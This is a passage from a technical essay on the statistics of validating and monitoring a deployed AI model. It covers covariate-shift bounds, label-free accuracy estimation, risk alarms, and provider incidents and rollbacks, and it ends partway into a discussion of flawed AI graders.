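For the assistant, this gives a bound of 3 × 3.8% = 11.4%. The bound holds for every covariate shift in which no input becomes more than three times as common. A provider could write that condition into a contract before it knows how its users will change.

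The bound is loose because it allows for every error falling on the inputs whose share of traffic grew most. If all of the assistant's errors had been medical, its medical error rate would have been 19%, and its overall error rate with medical questions at 60% of traffic would be 11.4%. But the errors are spread over three subjects. Using the known error rate for each, the worst mix in which no subject more than triples its share is 60% medical and 40% legal, with an overall error rate of 6.4%. Error rates by subject therefore make the guarantee much tighter, as long as the questions within each subject stay the same.

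If some inputs are up to three times as common in use as in the test (a ratio of 3), a provider relying only on the overall test figure would have to show a failure rate below 1.7% in the test to promise at most 5% in use. If users start asking something the test never contained, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound.

### Prompt Risk Control

Estimated weights can be wrong, so a performance bound has to allow for errors in the weights as well as sampling error. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) gives a method that allows for both. The method calculates an upper limit on the risk of each candidate prompt and keeps the prompts whose limit is low enough. Prompts here are the fixed instructions that a developer adds to every user's question.

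Risk can be measured by something other than the average loss. In one experiment, Zollo and colleagues required 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of a chatbot's replies would score 0.05 or less for toxicity. They tried 20 prompts on 3,500 questions. The prompt with the best helpfulness score broke the limit on new test data, while the most helpful of the prompts that had passed kept to it. In another experiment, on summaries of patients' questions, they limited how unequally losses were distributed across the questions.

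Those guarantees require test inputs to come from the same distribution as deployment inputs. As an example of covariate shift, Zollo and colleagues imagine a hospital that wants summaries of its doctors' notes. It has old notes with good summaries from another hospital, but its own notes have no summaries and a different seasonal mix of diagnoses. Their method has five steps.

1. Train a classifier to tell the old inputs from the new ones, and calculate a range for each weight that holds with a stated probability.
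2. Keep each old example with a probability proportional to its estimated weight, so that the remaining ones resemble the new inputs.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the losses among the examples that remain.
4. Raise that limit to allow for the uncertainty in the weights.
5. Derive from it the limit on the chosen risk, such as the median or the average of the worst cases.

The second step would keep all 200 medical questions from the assistant's 1,000 test questions, along with about 67 legal and 67 programming questions. That leaves a third of the sample, split 60/20/20. This wastes more data than weighting does, but the remaining questions behave like an ordinary random sample, so the usual statistical methods apply.

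Zollo and colleagues tested the method on a severe shift. They used 40,000 scored examples from ordinary chatbot questions and 38,961 unscored questions from a red team, people who deliberately try to make a model say harmful things, to set a limit on the median toxicity of replies to the red team. The limit calculated from the ordinary questions alone was 0.00078, which failed by a small margin because the observed median was 0.00083. The limit that allowed for the shift held, but at 0.01541 it was nearly 19 times the observed value. The two sources of error each had a 5% allowance, so the guarantee holds with 90% confidence. The median is also an odd measure to limit here, because a red team's purpose is to find the worst replies, and half of the replies could be much more toxic without affecting the median.

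### Differences that the weights miss

A classifier can only weight by differences it can detect. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026, preprint) describes two ways it can miss an important difference. The text may leave out relevant information, such as whether the person asking is a nurse or a frightened parent, or the numerical representation the classifier uses may lose information that the text contains.

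Lin and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and on MATH-Perturb, which alters those problems in two versions. One changes surface details such as the numbers, and the other changes the reasoning required. They estimated the model's performance on the altered problems from its graded answers to the originals. Their "doubly robust" estimate combines weights with a second model that predicts the loss, and it is correct if either component is. The estimate overstated performance on both versions, and by more when the reasoning had changed. Most of the models they used to calculate weights, including BERT, an older language model, barely distinguished the original problems from those that required new reasoning.

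Lin and colleagues expected GPT-4.1 to have seen MATH in training but not MATH-Perturb. If so, one omitted variable may have been whether the model had been trained on the problem, which no classifier can determine from its text. A provider that fine-tunes on users' questions and tests on similar ones can have the same difficulty.

They propose adding a margin for whatever the weights miss:

$$\text{worst-case risk} = \text{estimate} + \rho\, C_Y C_D\, \sigma\, \nu.$$

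Here $\sigma$ is the typical error in predicting the loss, and $\nu^2$ is the average squared weight. Both come from the data. The other three factors describe how strongly the omitted variables affect the loss and the weights, and how closely those two effects are correlated. For the assistant, weighted by subject, $\sigma\nu$ is about 0.27. If the product of the other three factors is 0.1, the limit rises from 6.0% to 8.7%.

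A provider can't determine that product from unlabelled data. Lin and colleagues suggest estimating it by deliberately leaving out information one has and seeing how much the estimate changes. This is sensible, but it assumes the unknown variables matter about as much as the known ones. When Lin and colleagues trained other, simpler models to do well in this worst case, the best value of the product was about 0.8 on one dataset and 0.06 on another, so a provider can't use a figure from someone else's study.

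### Two worlds with the same questions

No amount of unlabelled data removes the need for such assumptions. Imagine two worlds in which the assistant receives the same questions this week and gives the same answers with the same confidence. In one, the law has not changed and 4% of its legal answers are wrong. In the other, a new statute took effect on Monday and 30% are wrong. With the 60/20/20 mix, the overall error rate is 6.0% in the first world and 11.2% in the second.

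Last year's graded answers and this week's ungraded ones are the same in both worlds, so an estimator that uses only these data must give the same estimate in both. That estimate is wrong by at least 2.6 points in one of them.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can estimate accuracy on unlabelled data without assumptions about the shift. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows that covariate shift is a weak assumption on its own when training a model for new inputs. Success also requires that the old and new inputs be similar and that some available classifier do well on both. The paper also constructs pairs of tasks with identical training data where reweighting greatly improves the result on one task and badly damages it on the other.

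Under covariate shift, every question keeps its correct answer. This isn't enough, because almost every question put to an assistant is worded in a new way, and knowing that the correct answer hasn't changed doesn't help if nobody has graded the question. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* proves that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, although in some settings most of those examples can be unlabelled.

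A lawyer could tell the two worlds apart by grading just 20 of this week's legal answers, since about six will be wrong in one world and about one in the other. An AI grader could then judge thousands more, and a method called prediction-powered inference would use the human grades to correct its average. How much this reduces the standard error, compared with using the human grades alone, depends on the AI grader's quality. The grader described earlier, which flags 5% of right answers, would reduce it by only about 5%.

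### Confidence in place of grades

Methods that estimate accuracy without labels assume that some observable property of the model's answers continues to track its errors. The obvious one is confidence, the probability the model assigns to its own answer. A model is "calibrated" if it is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, and likewise at every other confidence level. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy.

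Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence, requires less than that. The provider sets a confidence threshold so that the share of test answers below it equals the test error rate. For example, if 38 of 1,000 test answers were wrong and 38 had a confidence below 70%, the threshold would be 70%. If 6% of live answers then fall below 70%, the provider estimates an error rate of 6%. The answers below the threshold need not be the wrong ones. The estimate is accurate as long as the share of answers below the threshold still equals the error rate when the inputs change. The method is less accurate when the new data include subpopulations that were missing from the labelled data. It also fails on the changed law, because the assistant gives last year's notice period with the same confidence as before.

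Recent work gives little reason to expect language models' confidence to stay calibrated when inputs shift. According to *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), deep networks are well calibrated only on inputs like those used to calibrate them. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a preprint, calibrated models on maths problems in some languages and tested them in others. The gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.14 for the models' own token probabilities and 0.08 for the proposed agreement-based method, which is still larger than the entire error rate that the assistant's bound allows. The preprint also notes that the method's statistical guarantee no longer applies once the inputs shift. A variant that combined agreement with token probabilities was well calibrated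 on familiar data but did worse than the raw probabilities when moved from one set of maths problems to another.

A threshold also applies to only one set of weights. Fine-tuning can make a model more confident without making it more accurate, so the provider has to set the threshold again for every version, using graded answers from that version.

### Agreement between models

Another approach is to compare several models' answers to the new questions. If the models often disagree, many of their answers must be wrong. But agreement doesn't show that the answers are right, because models can make the same mistake. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), a preprint, warns that agreement may even rise when the inputs shift, while the answers are consistently wrong.

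A more careful version relies on a pattern called agreement-on-the-line. Plot each model's accuracy on familiar inputs against its accuracy on new ones, on a suitable scale, and for many shifts the points fall close to a straight line. Now plot how often each pair of models agrees, again on familiar and new inputs. These points tend to fall on the same line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{old}}) + b, \qquad \Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{old}}) + b,$$

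where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Measuring agreement requires no correct answers, so the provider can find $a$ and $b$ from unlabelled questions and then convert each model's known accuracy into an estimate for the new inputs. If the agreement points don't form a line, the accuracy points generally don't either, which warns the provider not to use the method.

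*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested this on fine-tuned GPT, OPT and Llama models with up to 7 billion weights. The table gives each estimate's average error on the study's language tasks, as a percentage of the true score.

| New inputs | Agreement line | Confidence threshold | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on Reddit posts | 3.6% | 19.1% | 30.9% |
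| Questions on Amazon reviews | 3.6% | 24.4% | 34.9% |
| Questions on New York Times articles | 1.6% | 4.0% | 26.0% |
| Questions on new Wikipedia articles | 6.3% | 5.2% | 26.0% |
| Sentence pairs from other genres | 0.6% | 12.0% | 0.6% |
| Sentence pairs from image captions | 2.9% | 6.3% | 3.8% |

Agreement was clearly the best method overall, but it is still too imprecise for a strict bound. If the assistant's true accuracy is 94%, a relative error of 3.6% is about 3.4 percentage points, so the provider might estimate the error rate at 2.6% or 9.4% when it is actually 6%. The study excluded shifts where the agreement points didn't fall close to a line, offers no theoretical guarantee, and leaves long written answers for future work.

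Agreement may be more useful for choosing between models than for measuring one model's performance. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of such estimators on images, agreement ranked models almost correctly under two shifts, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98, even though the models were badly calibrated under both. But a correct ranking doesn't show whether even the best model meets the limit.

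Whether the relation holds after fine-tuning depends on what varied between training runs. When the researchers fine-tuned one base model several times, they got matching lines only if each run started with a different random final layer. Runs that differed in the order or selection of their training data agreed too much on new inputs, so the agreement line underestimated how much accuracy the models lost. On the Reddit questions, the average error of the estimates was 3.5% with random final layers, 9.6% with reordered data and 13.9% with different subsets of the data.

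This is a problem for a provider that wants to compare this week's assistant with last week's, because the two versions differ mainly in their latest training data and so probably agree too much in the same way. Models fine-tuned from different base models did give matching lines, so the provider could fine-tune two or three unrelated open models on the same task and use those for comparison. They would need the fine-tuning because the study found agreement unreliable for models straight from pretraining.

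### When fine-tuning makes a model more fragile

An update reduces robustness to a shift if it widens the gap between the model's error rates in use and in the test. In the example above, the gap was 2.2 points for the incumbent and 3.3 for the candidate, so the update looked 1.1 points better on the old mix than on the new one.

A wider gap can be harmless. An update that removed every programming error and changed nothing else would lower the error rate from 3.8% to 2.8% on the old mix and from 6.0% to 5.6% on the new one. The gap grows to 2.8 points, but no group of users is worse off. The provider should therefore check the error rate in use as well as the gap.

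Foundation models usually lose less accuracy on unfamiliar inputs than networks trained from scratch, but fine-tuning can waste this advantage in at least two ways. The training data may contain an irrelevant feature that predicts the right answer, as when the model learned to prefer option C in Usama and Qadir's relabelling update. The data may also be very similar to the test, so that training raises the test score more than performance elsewhere. GPT-4.1's results on MATH and its altered versions fit this second pattern, though the model was probably exposed to MATH well before any task-specific fine-tuning.

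A model can have either problem and still do well on familiar inputs. To look for them, a provider can keep a small set of test questions in altered forms, with the answer options shuffled, the numbers changed or the text translated, and run both the incumbent and the candidate on it before each release. If the candidate's score drops more than the incumbent's when the form changes, the update has made the model more fragile, at least to those changes. Shuffling the options in news questions would have exposed the preference for option C straight away.

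## Monitoring after release

A set of altered questions tests only the changes that the provider thought of. Once a version is in service, users will word their questions in ways the provider did not anticipate. The provider can then monitor what people ask, what the assistant answers and how often it is wrong.

### Inputs, outputs and risk

Input monitoring compares recent questions with those in the test, for instance by subject, language or length. Output monitoring tracks properties of the answers that software can measure without knowing the correct answer, such as their length or how often the assistant refuses. Both take little effort and can cover all traffic within minutes. Risk monitoring estimates the error rate, so somebody has to grade a sample of answers.

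The performance bound limits only the error rate, and neither of the methods that take few resources reliably indicates that rate. The table shows four events and their effects on the assistant, which starts with an error rate of 3.8%.

| Event | Input alarm | Output alarm | New error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers flock to the assistant (mix 10/20/70) | yes | yes | 3.0% |
| An update makes answers shorter but no less correct | no | yes | 3.8% |
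| Hospitals adopt the assistant (mix 60/20/20) | yes | yes | 6.0% |
| A new statute raises legal errors from 4% to 30% | no | no | 11.6% |

The programmers and the hospitals trigger the same alarms, although the programmers lower the error rate and the hospitals raise it above the 5% limit. The statute causes the most damage but triggers no alarm, because the questions and answers stay the same.

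Alarms that take little effort to run are still useful, because they help the provider decide which outputs to grade. If medical questions triple, the provider can reweight its old results the same day to reflect the change.

### An alarm for rising risk

Inputs to a deployed model change all the time, so people would soon ignore an alarm that went off at every change. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) proposes an alarm that goes off only if the model's risk has risen by more than a tolerance.

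1. Choose a loss, a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and an acceptable chance of a false alarm, say 5%. Split that chance between the two limits below.
2. Before release, grade a sample of answers and calculate an upper limit $U$ on the risk.
3. In service, grade a random sample of answers as they come in. After each grade or batch, recalculate a lower limit $L_t$ on the average risk since release.
4. Raise the alarm as soon as $L_t > U + \varepsilon$.

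If the risk hasn't risen by more than $\varepsilon$, the alarm can go off only if $U$ is too low or $L_t$ is too high. The lower limit is anytime-valid, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 5% however often the provider checks. The proof holds for any kind of shift, even if the inputs keep changing during monitoring. Labels may also arrive late, but this delays the alarm.

Suppose the assistant got 38 of 1,000 questions wrong before release. Its upper limit is then about 5.2%, and with a tolerance of one percentage point, the alarm goes off only if the lower limit exceeds 6.2%. The hospitals' error rate of 6.0% would almost never set it off. The same share of errors on 10,000 questions would lower the alarm level to about 5.2%, so a larger release test makes later monitoring more sensitive. A provider with an absolute bound can compare $L_t$ with 5%, which Podkopaev and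 Ramdas also allow.

They tested the method on simulated data and on images. In one simulation, the share of one class rose from 25% to 85% in steps of ten points, and the alarm consistently detected the harm. On handwritten digits, they distorted the images in several ways and tested for a ten-point rise in the error rate. Clean images raised no alarm. Only moving the digit within the frame consistently raised one, although that distortion looks like the mildest to a person. In a test on photographs, the model gave a set of possible labels meant to include the right one 90% of the time. Only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog consistently reduced that rate by more than the five-point tolerance.

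The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed violations, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the model meets its bound. The no-detected-harm rule is a poor release test for the same reason.

To use monitoring as evidence for the bound, the provider also needs a running upper limit on the risk. If the upper limit is below 5%, the data support the bound, and if the lower limit is above 5%, they show a breach. If 5% lies between the two limits, the result is inconclusive. If the true error rate is 3.8%, a well-chosen betting test needs about 1,800 labels to show that the rate is below 5%. Collecting them takes five weeks at 50 labels a day, which is longer than the seven days for which the sample bound in the first section was valid.

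### How long an alarm takes

The average in step 3 goes back to the release date, which makes the alarm slow. Suppose the assistant runs for 100 days at 3.8% and then jumps to 8%. Even if somebody grades every answer, its average since release takes another 40 days to pass 5%. After a year at 3.8%, it would take 146 days. The average is accurate, but a clinic cares more about how the assistant performs for its current patients.

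To keep old, good results from hiding a recent decline, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising the alarm when any of the tests detects harm. With this method, false alarms will eventually happen. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a new test starts every day, the method guarantees only that false alarms come at least 20 days apart on average. Lowering the chance to 0.1% per test raises that minimum average to 1,000 days, but each test then needs about 2.3 times as many labels.

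The next table shows approximately how long a test started on the day of the change takes to detect a breach of the 5% limit. It assumes 50 labels a day and the best possible bets.

| New error rate | Labels, 5% false alarms | Days | Labels, 0.1% false alarms | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3,020 | 60 | 6,960 | 139 |
| 7% | 800 | 16 | 1,830 | 37 |
| 8% | 370 | 7 | 860 | 17 |
| 11.6% | 88 | 2 | 200 | 4 |

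Monitoring detects large failures much sooner than small breaches. The provider would notice the new statute within days, but the hospitals could use the assistant with a 6% error rate for two months before a test using 50 labels a day showed that it had exceeded its limit. Lowering the alarm threshold would give earlier alarms but also more false ones. Getting both earlier alarms and fewer false ones requires more labels.

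### A few human labels and many from a model

One way to get more from each label is to have another AI model grade many further answers. In Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, this model's labels replace missing ones, and a small number of true labels correct its mistakes. At each step, the estimated risk is

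$$\hat R_t = \eta\,\bar\ell^{\,\text{model}}_{\text{unlabelled}} + \left(\bar\ell^{\,\text{true}}_{\text{labelled}} - \eta\,\bar\ell^{\,\text{model}}_{\text{labelled}}\right),$$

where each $\bar\ell$ is an average loss and $\eta$ sets how much the estimate relies on the model. Take $\eta = 1$, and suppose an AI grader marks 10.1% of 750 answers wrong. On another 50 answers it marks 10% wrong, while physicians mark 6% wrong. It is evidently too strict by four points, so the estimate is 6.1%.

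Because the provider repeats the correction at every step with some new true labels, the estimate stays right on average even if the shift makes the AI grader less accurate. The provider doesn't need earlier measurements of the grader's accuracy.

In the experiments, each step had one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs. On images with gradually increasing noise, the average risk passed the permitted level at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which uses only true labels, raised one at about step 800. A method that uses no labels did not raise an alarm.

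The language-model test used Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, on questions from several public benchmarks. From step 200, the researchers added questions that a larger model had failed, and the average risk rose above the permitted level at step 280. With true labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530. The table shows when the alarm came if different labelling models supplemented the true labels, with $\eta$ either fixed at 1 or adjusted from past data.

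| Labelling model | Alarm, fixed $\eta$ | Alarm, adjusted $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

The weakest labelling model gave practically no gain when $\eta$ was fixed. Adding the model's labels makes the estimate less noisy but also widens the range of values it can take, and the limit has to allow for that range. The method therefore helps only if the reduction in noise outweighs the effect of the wider range.

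Even the best result shortens the delay after step 280 only modestly, from about 250 labels to 170, or about a day and a half at 50 labels a day. Zhang, Cai and colleagues also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm in most of their experiments. That might be acceptable if an alarm only prompts someone to look at the data, but a provider that paid compensation after each alarm would want a much lower figure.

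### Should monitoring be standard?

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals need tests with known error rates. It cites a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release. Where monitoring exists, according to the paper, clinicians often do it by hand and at irregular intervals, so patients may be harmed before anyone notices a decline in performance.

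They would test for changes in the data and changes in performance separately, and compare performance with both its level at release and a fixed minimum. This is sensible, but their tests start by assuming that performance is still acceptable. They describe one test as useful for showing that performance has held up, but failing to detect a decline would again be weak evidence of that. Their basic tests also compare two fixed samples. A hospital that repeated such a test every week without a correction would get more false alarms than it expected, as Podkopaev and Ramdas showed in simulations.

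Labeling takes a lot of time. If a physician needs five minutes to grade an answer, 50 labels a day take about four hours. Some labels never become available, for example when nobody finds out whether a patient who was sent home should have been treated. Others arrive too late. If the outcome is readmission within 90 days, a model updated weekly will have gone through about 13 versions before the first result arrives, and a model updated every five hours will have gone through 432.

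Dolin and colleagues list most of these problems as open research questions. Hospitals can use substitute measures, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90, or billing codes instead of a diagnosis. But a substitute may be inaccurate, and its relation to the real outcome can change over time. Choosing the most informative cases to label may also help. Slow declines in performance remain difficult to detect because most existing tests are designed for sudden ones.

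A hospital that monitors only how well a model ranks patients by risk can miss growing errors in the model's stated probabilities. In a toy simulation in *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026), the model's ranking ability stays stable for a year while the average error in its probabilities rises from 0.02 to 0.12.

Dolin and colleagues leave out generative models because they consider monitoring unsolved even for simpler ones. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does cover them, drawing on three workshops and 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The report, published in March 2026, mostly describes problems. Its open questions include how often to monitor and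 how to balance automated checks against human ones, and practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance. Providers still have no official number of labels or alarm threshold to use.

### Fourteen versions in three days

Frequent updates make the shortage of labels much worse. In the section on release tests, 149 answers without an error were enough to show an error rate below 2%. At 50 labels a day, collecting that many takes about three days. A provider that updates every five hours, as Cursor does, ships about 14 versions in that time, so each version gets ten or eleven labels. Ten labels without an error can only show that the error rate is below 26%. The provider would need about 715 labels a day to collect 149 for every version.

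The provider could instead pool the labels from all 14 versions. If all 149 answers are clean, they support a limit of 2% on the service's average error rate over those three days. This holds even if error rates differ between versions, because a clean run is less likely with varying rates than with a constant rate that has the same average. Pooling therefore suits a provider that has promised an average error rate over a period.

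The pooled record shows very little about any one version. If one of the 14 versions had an error rate of 20% and the others made no errors, the average would be 1.4%, and there would be about a one in ten chance that the bad version's own labels showed no errors. The validation argument is about the newest version, which also has the fewest labels. On the day of its release, the pooled record contains only labels for earlier versions.

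Pooling can also hide a trend. The provider could look for one by giving more weight to recent labels, but this would reduce the effective number of labels and widen the limits.

A better solution is to keep one well-tested version as a reference and leave a small share of users on it, so that the provider can continue to collect labels for its answers. The provider can then count how often each new version disagrees with the reference on live questions and add that rate to the reference's error limit, as in a release test. For open-ended writing, where this doesn't work, the provider has to grade more answers or release less often.

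### Worse answers from the same weights

A service can also get worse even when nobody has trained a new model. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults degraded answers from Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the faults in unusual detail, though it is the company's own account.

On August 5, Anthropic's systems began sending about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 25, a faulty setting on another group of servers caused the models to occasionally pick very improbable tokens, so the answer to an English question might contain a Thai word. New code for choosing tokens, deployed around the same time, triggered a hidden fault in a compiler, the software that prepares programs for the chips. This fault sometimes excluded the most probable token.

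On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made the misrouting worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because once a conversation reached a wrong server, it tended to stay there.

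Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell the complaints from normal variation. Its evaluations didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Releasing changes to small groups of users first didn't catch the faults either. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the symptoms differed between platforms. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's traffic change.

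A risk monitor would also have had trouble detecting the misrouting. Even if every misrouted request had produced a wrong answer, misrouting 0.8% of requests would have raised the error rate by at most 0.8 points, which is within the assistant's tolerance. With 50 random labels a day, the provider would see an affected answer about once every two and a half days, compared with eight a day if 16% of requests were misrouted. Recording which server produced each graded answer would help, because the provider could then monitor each group of servers as a separate slice.

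The Thai words, however, are easy to find without any grading. Anthropic has since added checks for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also promised to use more sensitive evaluations and to run them continuously on the systems that serve users. Running them there is probably the most important change, because evaluating a copy of the model on a test server would not have shown the routing fault.

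InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes a similar episode in 2026 to three changes to Claude Code that left the model's weights unaffected. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users soon found the tool less intelligent, however, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. A caching fault lasted from March 26 to April 10. On April 16, the company added an instruction to be less wordy, which hurt code quality, and removed it four days later. Anthropic again found that neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the tool had reproduced the problems at first.

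These cases broaden the fourth premise of the validation argument. The whole service has to match the tested version, including the servers, the code that picks tokens, the default settings and the instructions. In NIST's terms, the 2025 faults were operational, but users experienced them as a loss of functionality.

### Changes made by a supplier

A clinic that builds its assistant on another company's model can't see most of these changes. But it can ask the model the same questions every night, as Innolitics suggested, and count how many answers differ from the recorded ones. With 500 multiple-choice questions and the rounding effects that Usama and Qadir measured, four or five answers might change even if the supplier changed nothing. If an update changed 10% of the answers, the clinic would see about 50 differences the next morning.

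A small fault is harder to find this way. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, about four of the 500 would be affected, which is within the usual variation. Because misrouted conversations tended to stay on the same server, a nightly test run as one conversation could be affected entirely or not at all.

The clinic's monitoring results also depend on where it buys the model. Misrouting peaked at 16% for Sonnet 4 as a whole but at 0.18% on Amazon's platform, and on Google's it affected less than 0.0004% of requests. Two clinics using the same model in the same week through different platforms could have correctly reached opposite conclusions about it.

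The nightly test shows only that some answers changed, so the clinic has to grade those answers to find out whether they got worse. If they did, it needs a way to respond. A contract that fixes the model version protects the clinic from new weights, but it wouldn't have helped in August 2025, when the weights stayed the same.

### Rolling back

The quickest response to an alarm is usually to restore an earlier version of the model. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in about a day. Rolling back takes little effort and is easy to reverse, so a provider can reasonably do it on weaker evidence than it would need to announce a breach of contract.

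Retraining is a riskier response, because it produces another version that needs testing. *ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025) describes a system of AI agents that automatically retrains medical image classifiers when any measure falls by more than 5%. It retrained eight of 18 models. For six of the eight, the "new" images were a random part of the same dataset, so there was no deliberate change to detect, and some of the declines may have been chance. A fixed threshold that ignores sample size will trigger unnecessary retraining, and each unnecessary update could damage the model.

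Rolling back works only if the update caused the problem. If a new statute has made the model's answers out of date, last month's version is just as wrong as this month's. If the hospitals have changed the mix of questions, the old version may do worse on the new mix than the current one, and its old test results don't show whether it will. If it has time, the provider should run both versions on current questions before it switches.

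Rollback also requires choosing which earlier version to restore. Under a five-hour cycle with 50 labels a day, a rise to 8% takes about a week to detect, and about 35 versions are released in that time. The labels pooled across these versions don't show when the decline began. The safest choice is the last version with enough evidence of its own, which may be weeks old and lack every improvement since.

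Other parts of the service may have changed in the meantime. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for an error in token selection. It removed the workaround in August 2025, believing that new code had fixed the cause, and this exposed a compiler fault that the workaround had hidden. Anthropic reversed the change for one model on September 4 and for a second on September 12, the day its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), first listed the second model as affected. It also reversed the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had not been able to reproduce the fault there.

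Restoring the weights doesn't undo what the bad version did. Patients may have acted on its answers, and in a loop like Cursor's, its conversations with users are already in the data for the next round of training. The provider has to remove those conversations too, or it may train the same fault into the restored version.

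## When scores stop measuring the intended property

A provider relies on a score to decide which version to release, when to raise an alarm and which version to restore. If the score no longer measures the property named in the bound, the first premise of the validation argument is false, and the assistant can violate the bound while passing every test. A score can stop measuring the property for several unrelated reasons, and a check for one usually misses the others.

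### Graders that miss errors

Suppose 5% of the assistant's answers are wrong. An AI grader misses a fifth of the wrong answers but never flags a right one, so it reports an error rate of

$$5\% \times 0.8 = 4\%.$$

An assistant with a true error rate of 6% would have a measured error rate of 4.8% and seem to meet a 5% limit. The tolerance for a candidate being worse than the incumbent also becomes looser, because a true gap of 1.25 points is measured as only one point.

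If the provider knows that the grader misses 20% of errors, it can correct the reported error rate by dividing it by 0.8. But it has to estimate the miss rate from answers that people have also graded, and only about 50 in 1,000 of those will be wrong. If the grader misses ten of the 50, the margin of error on the miss rate is about 11 percentage points, so the true error rate behind a reported 4% could be from about 4.4% to 5.8%.

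Most graders also flag some right answers. If this one flags 1% of them, the measured error rate is 4.95% when the true rate is 5%. The two rates are close only because the grader's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. When the true rate is 8%, the measured rate is 7.3%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that, in general, an imperfect grader overstates the error rate when errors are rare and understates it when they are common.

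Some AI graders miss far more than a fifth of the errors they are meant to catch. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, preprint, November 2026) discusses software that writes up a doctor's visit but leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. In one experiment it cites, AI graders of eight designs were good at spotting added or altered facts, but only slightly better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. Telling the graders to check for completeness didn't solve the problem, though they improved somewhat when they compared each fact in the transcript with the note. In a study of software for paediatric decisions, graders passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

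A grader can have a high rate of agreement with clinicians and still miss unsafe notes. Abou Mrad and colleagues give a constructed example with 100 notes, five of them unsafe. The grader passes all five and flags five safe notes, yet it agrees with the clinicians on 90% of the notes.

The provider can check for missed errors by having clinicians grade a random sample of the answers that the grader passed. This won't catch errors that the clinicians also miss, and clinicians don't always agree on what counts as an error. In an audit of 124 urology consultations, three urologists reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful.

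### A correction that fits only one version

A grader may miss different shares of the incumbent's and the candidate's errors. Suppose it misses 20% of the incumbent's but 40% of the candidate's, perhaps because the candidate words its mistakes more convincingly. If the true error rates are 5% and 6%, the measured rates are 4% and 3.6%, so the worse model looks better. Dividing both figures by 0.8, to correct for the errors missed in the incumbent's output, doesn't change the order.

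*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of AI graders misranking two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate on a set of biology questions, but two AI graders put it about 12 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same estimates of the grader's accuracy increased the apparent gap to 22 points with one grader and 33 with the other. The best method, which used separate human grades for each model, put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points.

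An incumbent and a candidate fine-tuned from it are more alike than Gemma and Qwen, so the distortion is probably smaller. The provider still has to check by having people grade some of each version's answers and comparing the grader's accuracy on each. A large difference in accuracy is a clear warning of distortion, but a small one is weaker evidence that there is none. On mathematics questions, the grader's accuracy didn't differ clearly between the models, yet the shared correction still showed a definite gap between two models that were practically tied.

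### Panels of graders

Using several AI graders and taking a majority vote helps only if they make different mistakes. If the average correlation between the errors of $n$ graders is $\rho$, a standard formula for the number of independent graders they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

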